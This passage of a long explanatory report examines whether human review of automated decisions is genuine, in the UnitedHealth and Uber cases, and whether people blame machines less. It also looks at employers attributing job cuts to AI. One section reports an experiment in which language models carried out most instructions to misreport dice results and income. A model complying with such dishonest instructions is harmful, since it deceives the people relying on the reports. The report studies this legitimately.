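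An investigator would need the reverse of the York office, a place where the management changed but the software stayed the same. UnitedHealth may have had one. It told the court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. If denials there rose as fast as they did for nursing facilities, a company policy would be the better explanation. If they barely changed, that would point to the tool. The families asked for documents about these other facilities, but the court refused because they had offered no evidence that practices there were relevant. The ruling was a reasonable application of the discovery rules, but it may deprive the families of the most informative comparison in the case. The comparison could help either side, so UnitedHealth might have wanted it too.

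Another test could compare the date each patient's coverage ended with the predicted date. If doctors were deciding, the actual dates should scatter around the predictions, because patients recover at different speeds. If coverage for 95 out of 100 patients stopped within a day of the prediction, it would be hard to believe that doctors were deciding much. Records on pay and evaluations would then become important, since staff whose bosses judged them on sticking to the prediction could produce the same pattern while formally making every decision themselves.

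The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the families until September 14 to submit expert evidence for a class action. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on August 17, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defense about insurance premiums. By then nobody had ruled on whether software or doctors made the decisions.

### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

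A court in Europe, where data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, has ruled on the same question. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and its privacy notice said that it used automated decision-making in such cases. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that software took only the initial step and that two members of its risk team made the final decision after considering other facts.

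On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this account for three of the four drivers. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". This reversed the lower court on that point. The problem was mostly a lack of evidence from Uber. Uber said that its team in Krakow investigated every case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. TaxiPoint reports that Uber also had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. If the reviewers had cleared, say, 200 of every 1,000 drivers whom the software flagged, a one-page table showing this would have been strong evidence for Uber.

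The fourth driver lost on this issue. Neither side disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. The interview helped Uber's case more than its written protocols, which required employees to look beyond the software's output.

Uber then gave two drivers little more than additional information about the human review. In October 2023 the district court found that this did not comply with the appeal court's order to explain the automated decisions. ADCU, the union that backed the drivers, reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the penalty was growing by €4,000 a day. The appeal court's April 2023 ruling may even have strengthened the incentive to claim human review. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticizes it for giving people a right to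 an explanation only when a decision is fully automated, although software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 to suspend drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and to deactivate them permanently for persistently low ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, had passed on the drivers' complaints, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's reply that it never automated permanent deactivations and removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is few enough for Uber to show who looked at each file and when. The European Data Protection Board's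 *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October that Uber had appealed and that no court had made a final ruling.

### Reviewers who agree because the system is right

A reviewer who approves everything may still be doing the job. Suppose that the firm's software is right 97% of the time, and that a careful manager catches every mistake. The chance that the manager finds nothing to correct in 40 cases is

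0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

so about three careful managers in ten would approve the whole list. Over 1,000 cases the chance falls to about 6 in 100 trillion. This is why the lack of any recorded disagreement counted for so much in the humanities grants case, with its hundreds of labels, and why 40 clicks on "approve" prove little.

The calculation depends on the 97%, which the two sides usually dispute. A firm that claims its software is nearly perfect can explain any approval rate, however high. Investigators can avoid this dispute by looking only at cases in which the system was certainly wrong. Suppose the import error that halved Asha's attendance figure also affected nine other people on the list, and each person's file contained the correct figure. A manager who opened the files and caught such errors 80% of the time would miss all ten with a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. A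 manager who approved all ten was almost certainly not reading the files.

In the child abuse study, a fault caused the tool to show staff some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. If they had been accepting recommendations without checking them, they would have followed right and wrong scores equally often. An organization that wants to prove that its reviewers are paying attention could run the same test deliberately by adding a few files with known errors to the queue.

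Recorded review times can overstate or understate how long someone spent on a decision. A screen left open over lunch can add an hour, while a manager who read the appraisals on paper the night before might approve 40 in three minutes. Checking whether the time varies with the work is more useful. If every approval took between four and five seconds, whether the file had two pages or sixty, the manager wasn't reading the files on the screen and should be able to say where they read them. A fast review can also be legitimate when the check is trivial. Cigna's doctors might say that the medical judgment went into the list of accepted diagnoses, and that matching a claim to the list takes a second. That could be a reasonable way to run an insurer, but it would mean that a rule decided the claim and a doctor only signed it.

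Missing scores can make any of these calculations unreliable. An investigator can test for this by filling the gaps in the way that most favors the organization and checking whether the pattern remains. Suppose that five of the 11 signers whom the directors added to the list have no score on file, and the firm says they belonged in the bottom 40 all along. Accepting that leaves seven swaps, six of them signers, and the probability of getting that many signers by chance is still about 2 in 10 million. The gaps can also be evidence. If the firm had lost a tenth of its scores by accident, about one of the 12 people it swapped in should lack a score. If all 12 lack one, the firm can't show that the software ever ranked them.

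## Experiments on whether blaming a machine works

The directors of the 400-person firm could say that they had no reason to lie about the software, because nobody thinks better of a company that lets a program choose whom to dismiss. Psychologists and economists have tested similar claims by asking people to judge the same harm with and without a machine involved. In their experiments, blaming a machine helped most against accusations of prejudice. It helped less, and sometimes backfired, when a person clearly made the final decision.

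### Paying for a wrong answer

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether to use their own answers or a substitute's. For about half, the substitute was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer picked one puzzle at random, and a third person earned money if the answer was correct. That person could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

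The average response to a wrong answer was still a small reward, so punishment mostly meant a smaller reward. In the algorithm group, choosers got €0.85 when their own answer was wrong and €1.30 when the algorithm's was. In the other group, they got €0.73 for their own mistake and €0.83 for their substitute's. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

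The evidence for that comparison is weak. Choosers gained about 44 cents by using the algorithm and about 10 cents by using another person. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two gains differ. Based on the published p-values, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five if machines and people made equally good excuses.

### Anger at the act and anger at the company

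Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, report eight studies modeled on a résumé-screening tool that Amazon built. The tool marked down applications that mentioned women's clubs or colleges, though Amazon says it never used the tool. In most of the studies, participants read about an invented company, AeonTech, that hired almost no women as software engineers because women got low ratings at the first stage. Some participants read that a personnel specialist gave these ratings, and others that an algorithm did. The table gives participants' average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, in four of the studies.

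| What participants rated | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company, before hearing of any discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company, after hearing of it | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Blame and anger toward the company, when comparing two companies | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

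The algorithm reduced outrage at the discrimination itself by 12 points among 770 Americans. It didn't clearly reduce outrage at the company, which is more relevant to the directors. Participants disliked the company for using an algorithm before they knew of any harm. Once they knew, they were about equally angry at both versions of the company, and the remaining four-point gap could easily be chance. When participants compared two companies side by side, the one with the algorithm came out five points better. It got less credit when its hiring favored women.

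An early sample of 240 people in the outrage study showed no significant difference, so Bigman and colleagues publicly registered a plan to recruit more people, then did so. The effect appeared in five further samples, but its size ranged from a quarter to four-fifths of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. It was smallest in the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population.

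For the liability question, 225 men from the US and Canada read that rejected women were suing under Title VII and that the claim required intentional prejudice. They found the company less liable when an algorithm had given the ratings. That is arguably the right legal answer if an algorithm really did give the ratings and nobody intended it to discriminate. But a firm that falsely blamed its software would also benefit, because jurors would apply the same reasoning to false facts.

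Whether the excuse works depends on what people believe about motive. In another of the studies, with 783 participants, an algorithm's decisions caused about as much outrage as a man's (5.83 against 5.85 out of 7) when the algorithm came from a software company known for treating women badly. Outrage was 5.52 when participants knew nothing about the programmers, and 4.96 when the software came from a company run by women and known for equal pay. Evidence that the directors had changed their formula after the overtime complaint might also remove the benefit of blaming it, though nobody in these scenarios had rigged the software on purpose.

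Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who rated their own knowledge of AI highest showed the largest drop in outrage when an algorithm rather than a person discriminated.

### When a person has the last word

In the AeonTech scenarios, the algorithm did the screening alone, but judges and managers more often receive a recommendation and then decide. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy) tested whether following such a recommendation protects the decision-maker from blame. About 4,200 Americans in three samples read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm had recommended either probation or prison. The first two samples also included versions in which a probation officer advised the judge.

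In the first two samples, a judge who followed the algorithm got about 9 points more blame on a 100-point scale than one who decided alone, contrary to legal scholars' worry that such a judge would escape blame. A judge who overruled the algorithm got about 6 points more. Advice from the probation officer had a similar effect. In the third sample the increases were smaller and not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the algorithm made little difference to the judge's blame. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge less as a result.

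The answers to the follow-up questions suggest why. People who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to say the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and those who said so blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of agreeing, but warn that the estimate isn't very robust.

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from researchers at MIT, found instead that people held a human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision. Participants judged decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare whose results suggested bias. They assigned less responsibility to the human even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. The reduction was about the same as for advice from a human. The published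 summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) also found that human and AI advice reduce punishment by similar amounts. Participants punished selfish people less when those people had received selfish advice than when they had received none, and more when they had ignored advice to be generous. Participants considered people who followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than people who followed a human's, but punished both equally. If this carries over to employers, the directors who swapped 12 names would have been better off not running the software, because ignoring its list could count against them.

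Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied cases in which nobody can tell who made the mistake. In four studies with 1,801 participants, a two-member team at a bank handled loans badly, for example by discriminating against applicants. Participants held a person more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. This held even when they imagined being that person. The data best supported the explanation that people think an AI has less freedom to choose.

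This supports the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame. It also suggests that an organization might gain from using AI even if nobody accepts the machine as an excuse, because an employee would take more of the blame. These experiments can't confirm that, because they compare responsibility within a team and don't measure how much blame the bank would escape. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not register their plans in advance.

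### Whether people use the excuse

Blaming a machine could work even if few people think to do it. In the logic-puzzle experiment, 56% of participants with an algorithm available let it answer for them, compared with 46% of those with a human substitute, a difference that could be chance. Those who delegated mostly thought they had done badly on the puzzles, and Feier and colleagues found no sign that people were trying to avoid punishment.

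Kirchkamp and Strobel studied people's own sense of guilt with a dictator game, in which a player decides how to divide money with someone who has no say. Some players shared the decision with another person and some with a machine. According to Feier and colleagues, players felt about as responsible and as guilty in both cases. They chose the selfish option somewhat less often with a machine, but the difference was not statistically significant.

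The way people give a machine its instructions seems to matter more. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task in which people watch ten die rolls and report them, earning one cent for each point they report. Anyone can cheat by reporting higher numbers. In two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, about 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

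- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if it's a 2, report a 6".
- About 50% were honest when they chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The last figure needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who picked a position at random would have been honest 14% of the time. However, Köbis and colleagues repeated the analysis using the numbers that the machines or participants reported, and their main findings held. They argue that a vague instruction lets people get a dishonest result without spelling it out. The directors of the 400-person firm could do something similar by asking an AI agent for "the forty people we would miss least" and never mentioning the overtime complaint.

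Vague instructions did not lead more people to delegate, though. When participants in the larger study could choose, about half delegated, regardless of which method was available.

In later studies, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a person and some for a language model. In the dice task, they asked people and machines to cheat about equally often. In a tax version, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of income and people to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. But human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing, while the language models carried out about 95% in the dice task and 60% in the tax task.

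Those models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all long superseded, so the rates may not apply to current models. The most effective way to stop them from misreporting was to end the instructions with an explicit ban on it. The human refusals are still relevant to layoffs, because a personnel officer told to invent low scores may refuse and may later testify about it. Software that complies removes that obstacle, but as Köbis and colleagues point out, delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

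Ozer and colleagues also cite evidence from real decisions. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky found that in marginal cases a lenient recommendation raised the chance of a lenient decision by about 50%. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if a released defendant reoffends. If so, the drunk-driving experiment implies that they are wrong about how the public assigns blame, but the belief could still affect their decisions. But the judges may simply have trusted the score, which would produce much the same bail figures.

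### Managers who don't trust the software

*Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested whether people prefer to hand unpleasant personnel decisions to an algorithm. Its 288 participants, mostly young professionals and graduate students in Germany, imagined being a company's chief information officer who had to predict how ten software engineers would perform. They could make the predictions themselves or let an algorithm do it. Some were told the predictions would decide promotions, and others dismissals.

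Only 23% chose the algorithm. Slightly more chose it for dismissals (25%) than for promotions (21%), but the difference could be due to chance. Participants were clearly less likely to use the algorithm if they had first watched it make predictions and get some wrong (15%, against 30% of the others), even though its average error was about the same as theirs. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that dislike of algorithms outweighs the wish to avoid blame.

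The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the participants had little blame to avoid. The engineers were imaginary, nobody would complain, and the participants' chance of winning a gift voucher depended on their predictions. The sample was also too small to rule out a real difference, since the true gap between dismissals and promotions could be anywhere from about 5 points in favor of promotions to 14 in favor of dismissals.

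Even if managers dislike algorithms as much as this suggests, their dislike would reduce only the number of genuinely automated decisions. A director who doesn't trust the scores has a reason to write the list by hand, and can still tell the staff that the software chose the names.

### Why the results differ

The type of accusation probably explains much of the disagreement. When a company is accused of rejecting women, people want to know whether someone was prejudiced, and the use of an algorithm makes that seem less likely. But if a judge releases a dangerous driver, people are more likely to wonder whether the judge was careful enough, and saying that the judge followed a recommendation does little to answer that. The MIT scenarios fit this explanation because they involved apparent bias, and people held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI was involved.

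Whether a person could have overridden the machine should also matter. Ozer's judge could always have done so, and participants who thought the judge should have assigned more blame. If the 400-person firm writes "the software selected you" in its letter, it leaves out that the directors could have changed the list. If the employees find out, the directors will be in much the same position as the judge.

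The people judging also differ. Bigman and colleagues mostly surveyed onlookers. In their large British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm rather than a person discriminated against women. Women's outrage fell less, and the drop was only borderline significant. That analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to expect dismissed employees to be less forgiving than people who read about them. Maasland and Weißmüller also cite experiments by Newman and colleagues in which people considered both layoffs and promotions less fair when an algorithm made the decision, though the gap was smaller for layoffs.

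The severity of the harm is a less convincing explanation. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a serious lending failure with a filing error, and the AI teammate shifted responsibility to the person by similar amounts, 14 and 11 points respectively. Severity could still matter at the extremes, since a death might make any excuse sound feeble and a lost bonus of a few cents might not be worth punishing, but none of these studies varied the harm from a trivial loss to a death.

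### What a dismissal letter adds

In all these scenarios, the researchers told participants who or what had made the decision, and participants had no particular reason to doubt it. The results therefore measure what an organization gains if people believe its account. They don't show how often people would believe a false account, or how angry they would be if they discovered the lie. An experiment could test both by giving some participants only the firm's letter and others the letter and the spreadsheet showing the 12 swaps.

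Real organizations also have to maintain their account for longer than a questionnaire takes, while employees compare notes, reporters call former managers, and lawyers ask for the system's settings. Most of the experiments concern one decision-maker, and the main evidence here on blame toward a company comes from Bigman and colleagues' studies. Participants' ratings may not predict their actions either. Ozer and colleagues found that the source of the judge's advice had no effect on whether participants would vote for the judge. Audiences also differ, and investors may welcome an announcement that angers staff.

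For the 400-person firm, these findings weaken the directors' claim that they had nothing to gain, especially if the dismissed employees allege discrimination. The findings are poor evidence that the directors lied, because many firms with the same incentive tell the truth. Evidence of what these directors expected to gain would be more useful. An email proposing to mention the software because staff would take the news better would be direct evidence of that expectation, even if staff did not take it better.

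## Job cuts attributed to AI: surveys, filings and labour data

An employer that mentions AI in a dismissal letter can be making either of two claims. The 400-person firm claimed that software chose whom to dismiss, which an investigator can test with scores and overrides. Other employers claim that AI now does the work, so they need fewer people. Either claim can be true while the other is false. For example, managers could pick every name by hand after an AI agent had taken over the invoices. Critics who doubt the second claim call it AI washing, a term for overstating AI's role to explain job cuts or sell a product.

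### What the Challenger figures count

American news reports about "AI layoffs" usually rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reasons the employers gave. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the totals, and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the number for which employers cited AI:

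| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers attributed 54,836 announced job cuts to AI in all of 2025. AI's share has risen partly because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. Government cuts alone fell by 92%. If employers had announced as many total cuts as they did in 2025, AI's share would have been about 12%.

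The roughly sixteenfold jump from October to November was too sudden to reflect improvements in AI, and it shows how much these figures depend on a few announcements. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut 20–30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's, and Challenger attributed them all to AI, one plan that runs to 2030 would make up about three-quarters of November's AI total.

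Challenger doesn't check whether an employer's reason is true, and employers don't always carry out the cuts they announce. An employer that cites AI may mean that software already does the work, or it may be guessing what software will do by 2030. It may also be cutting jobs to pay for data centers, without replacing those workers with software. Microsoft has pointed to its rising spending on AI, according to *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026).

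The number of job cuts attributed to AI is also small for the size of the US job market. Gallup cites an official figure of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. Challenger's count of cuts attributed to AI averages about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1% of that figure. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because Challenger counts announced cuts and the government estimates actual dismissals.

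### Managers who say they emphasize AI

The best-known evidence of AI washing comes from a survey by Resume.org, a website for job seekers. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports that 1,000 hiring managers took part. Of these, 59% said they stress AI when explaining layoffs or a hiring freeze because it "plays better with stakeholders" than a shortage of money.

The survey's other answers don't support the common reading of the 59% figure, that most companies lie about AI. According to *The Great Turnover*, the press release about the survey, 9% of the managers said AI had fully replaced certain roles, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45% reported little or no effect on staffing. If everyone in the first two groups was among the 59% who emphasized AI, then only about 5% of managers emphasized it despite seeing little or no effect. If everyone in the third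 group emphasized it, that share would be 45%. The published percentages are consistent with any value in that range.

The question also combined a practice with a motive, so a manager who mentions AI because it was a real factor had no obvious way to say so. Hiring managers may not write their company's announcements, and may know only what their superiors told them. Resume.org benefits when its findings make striking headlines.

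In a February 2026 Resume.org survey of nearly 1,000 US business leaders, AI was the sole reason for eliminating roles at 21% of companies and the main reason at another 19%, according to TechIntelPro. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 9% in the earlier survey. Both could be accurate if companies are eliminating roles before AI can do the work, but the results may differ only because the surveys asked different people different questions.

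### What national figures can test

Oxford Economics, a consultancy, argued in January 2026 that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, and suspected some of presenting ordinary layoffs as good news. Part of its argument was that national productivity growth generally hadn't sped up, as it should if many companies were replacing workers with AI. For example, if a 400-person firm dismissed 40 people and AI did all their work, output per worker would rise by a ninth (400 ÷ 360 ≈ 1.11).

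The Budget Lab at Yale University tracked the mix of occupations with an index that measures what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If a country goes from half clerks and half drivers to 45% clerks and 55% drivers, the index is 5 points. In October 2025 the lab reported that the American mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release in 2022 than it had in the early years of the internet, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT. The index can't identify the cause of a change, because moving a clerk's job to India affects the American figures in the same way as replacing the clerk with software.

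Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that talk of AI replacing workers "en masse" did not match the data (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Australia's central bank similarly said in November that AI had not yet led to widespread job losses, though job advertisements were weakening in occupations exposed to AI (Jose and Chen, *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*, 2026). Maguire (2026) describes Australian government research with similar findings.

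These findings count against mass replacement, but they are weak evidence on whether AI caused the cuts that employers have announced. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs. Even if every employer in Challenger's 2026 count was telling the truth and AI had taken over all 142,393 jobs, that would be about 0.09% of the total, too few to show up in national productivity or the mix of occupations.

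Monthly job figures don't show whether AI caused job losses either. AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4%. A weak economy could explain the lost jobs as easily as AI could, and employers attributed more of that month's announced cuts to economic conditions than to AI.

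### Evidence that AI is reducing jobs

Some studies with more detailed data do find an effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the large payroll company ADP and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison allowed for company-wide changes, so a firm's general financial trouble doesn't easily explain the result.

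Lichtinger and Hosseini, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), followed about 285,000 American companies. Those that adopted generative AI came to employ fewer junior staff than those that didn't, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Challenger's figures cover announced job cuts, so they leave out jobs that companies never advertised. They could therefore include some cuts that AI didn't cause and still miss a larger effect of AI on hiring.

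In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper based on surveys of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

All of this evidence is from early 2026 or before, and AI agents have improved quickly since then. They now do much of the coding and clerical work that they could only assist with in 2024. A company's claim in December 2026 that AI has taken over its invoices or routine programming is believable, and an outsider would need the company's records to disprove it.

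### Records that would settle a claim

Suppose the people the 400-person firm dismissed included ten invoice clerks, who each handled 800 invoices a month, and the directors tell the clerks an AI agent has taken over their work. If so, the agent's logs should show it doing that work before the clerks left, or at least a trial that gave the directors reason to expect it would cope. The directors should also be able to name the tasks it took over.

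The firm's monthly invoice records would then show how much of the claim is true. If the agent completes 5,000 of the 8,000 invoices without help, the other 3,000 are still enough work for almost four clerks:

3,000 ÷ 800 = 3.75

The agent therefore accounts for about six of the ten dismissals. The firm has moved the other jobs, nearly four, abroad if a contractor there processes the other 3,000, or has cut them from its payroll without automating the work if the remaining staff do it unpaid in the evenings.

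Rehiring can show that AI didn't take over the work, but not that the directors lied, because they may have overestimated the software. Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 after introducing an automated voice system that it said had reduced calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologized. Call volume settled the dispute, and the bank could have checked it before announcing the cuts.

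### Qantas and the work sent to India

On November 10, 2026, the Australian airline Qantas said it would cut about 850 office jobs under a deal with the consulting firm Accenture. Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026) reports that Accenture's teams in India will do most of the work, starting with finance, procurement, personnel and marketing by the middle of 2027. Chief executive Vanessa Hudson said AI and automation would play a central part and that "standing still is not an option for us".

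The Australian Services Union, which represents the affected staff, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs", Jose and Chen report. Uri Gal, a business professor at the University of Sydney, asked why the work must first go to other people if AI is making the jobs redundant. He thought the deal looked like ordinary outsourcing, and pointed out that a company can seem innovative by presenting a cost cut as part of an AI transformation. Qantas did not respond to the accusation of AI washing.

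Gal's question is a good one, but Qantas's announcement wasn't false on this point. Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026) quotes the airline's statement that the work would go mostly to teams in India "and in time be transformed further with automation and AI". The full sentence makes clear that the move to India comes first. "Launder" therefore overstates the case if it means hiding one's own part in a decision, as it does for Rubel, Castro and Pham. A fairer criticism is that Qantas emphasized the part of the plan that hasn't happened yet.

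Coles's explanation of a similar deal supports that criticism. In August the supermarket chain moved several hundred office jobs in its own arrangement with Accenture. The New Daily's *Coles to offshore hundreds of jobs in Accenture deal* (2026) quotes a spokesperson on strengthening technology and digital capabilities, but Novaknown reports that Coles also said plainly that "maintaining our cost leadership is critical". Qantas could have said the same, although its technology problem may also be real, since Hudson says the airline runs more than 1,000 old applications that were not designed to work together.

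Qantas's statements in August are harder to reconcile with the deal. The airline confirmed it was talking to Accenture but said "no decisions have been made", according to Australian Aviation's *Qantas moves to quell offshoring speculation*. The union says Qantas told it directly that there was no plan to send jobs abroad. Qantas denies giving that assurance. Minutes or emails from August and the date on the first draft of the contract would help settle the dispute.

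The number of people Accenture assigns to the work would be the most useful figure for judging the claim about AI. If it assigns 800 in mid-2027, software can account for only about 50 of the 850 jobs at that point. If it assigns 300, software may account for several hundred, unless Accenture's staff work faster or Qantas has dropped some of the tasks. Novaknown reports that Qantas has not disclosed how many roles software will replace and how many will move abroad. The contract probably contains an estimate, because Accenture had to set a price. Investors seemed to like the plan, and Qantas shares rose more than 6% that day, but oil prices also fell, so the rise doesn't show how much the mention of AI added.

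### Amazon's changing explanations

Amazon has been accused of giving inconsistent reasons for its job cuts. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to staff that AI was making the company more efficient, according to AfroTech. In October Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs. In her message announcing the cuts, Beth Galetti, its head of personnel, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said Amazon needed fewer layers of management. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He gave "culture" as the reason, and Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) quotes his explanation that a fast-growing company ends up with "a lot more layers".

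According to Invezz (2025), Jassy's account seemed to diverge from the one his executives had given. In a discrimination case, such a shift can be evidence of pretext. But both accounts mention layers, and Galetti did not say that AI was doing the work of the 14,000. She seems to have cited AI to explain why Amazon was in a hurry. Many readers understandably took her to mean that AI had replaced people, and Jassy's denial corrected that impression. His "not right now" also left Amazon free to cite AI later.

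Amazon mentioned AI even less in its later explanations. When it cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence unit in July 2026, a spokesperson said the company was "sharpening our focus" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). In December it cut fewer than 1,000 more jobs, in units including Kindle, books and personnel (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). Grace L. writes that Amazon insisted AI was not the reason, but the quoted spokesperson talked only about team structures. When a headline reports a denial, readers should check whether the quoted statement contains one.

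If Amazon cut jobs to remove layers, as Jassy said, managers should make up an unusually large share of those dismissed. AfroTech reports that the October cuts fell largely on middle management. But CNBC examined Amazon's layoff notices in four states and found that engineers made up nearly 40% of more than 4,700 cuts. Some of those engineers may have managed others. Amazon could settle the question by publishing the ratio of managers to other staff before and after the cuts. To find out whether AI took over the engineers' work, an investigator would compare how much the remaining engineers produced with AI tools before and after October.

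### New York's question about automation

New York requires larger employers to give the state 90 days' notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025 it became the first state to ask on the form whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason, and employers who answer yes must name the technology. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies had filed notices since then and that none had answered yes. Amazon was one of them, and its answer was consistent with what its CEO, Andy Jassy, had told investors.

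Critics see the result as proof that companies blame AI in public and deny it to the government. The arithmetic is less decisive. If 5% of companies that made layoffs had really done so because of automation, the chance that none of 160 would answer yes is

0.95¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,700. But the 5% in Challenger's figures for 2025 is a share of jobs, and a few large employers can account for most of those. If only 1% of companies were involved, the chance of no yes answers would be about one in five.

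The companies may also have given the answer that caused them the least trouble. Telling investors about AI can help a company's share price, while answering yes on the state's form brings only questions from reporters and unions. An employer can justify answering no by attributing the cuts to "restructuring", even if the restructuring followed the purchase of an AI agent. The state would get better answers if it asked for facts instead of reasons, such as which software now performs the tasks, when the employer first used it, and whether anyone outside the state will do part of the work.

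In November 2025 US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. Their bill also covered jobs that employers left unfilled because of AI, which would have captured the slower hiring that Lichtinger and Hosseini found. It would still have relied on employers to judge which layoffs and unfilled jobs were due to AI.

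### Automation that investors paid for

American regulators have been stricter about companies that make false claims about automation to attract money. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 it acted against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the system removed the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that people had to step in for the vast majority of orders.

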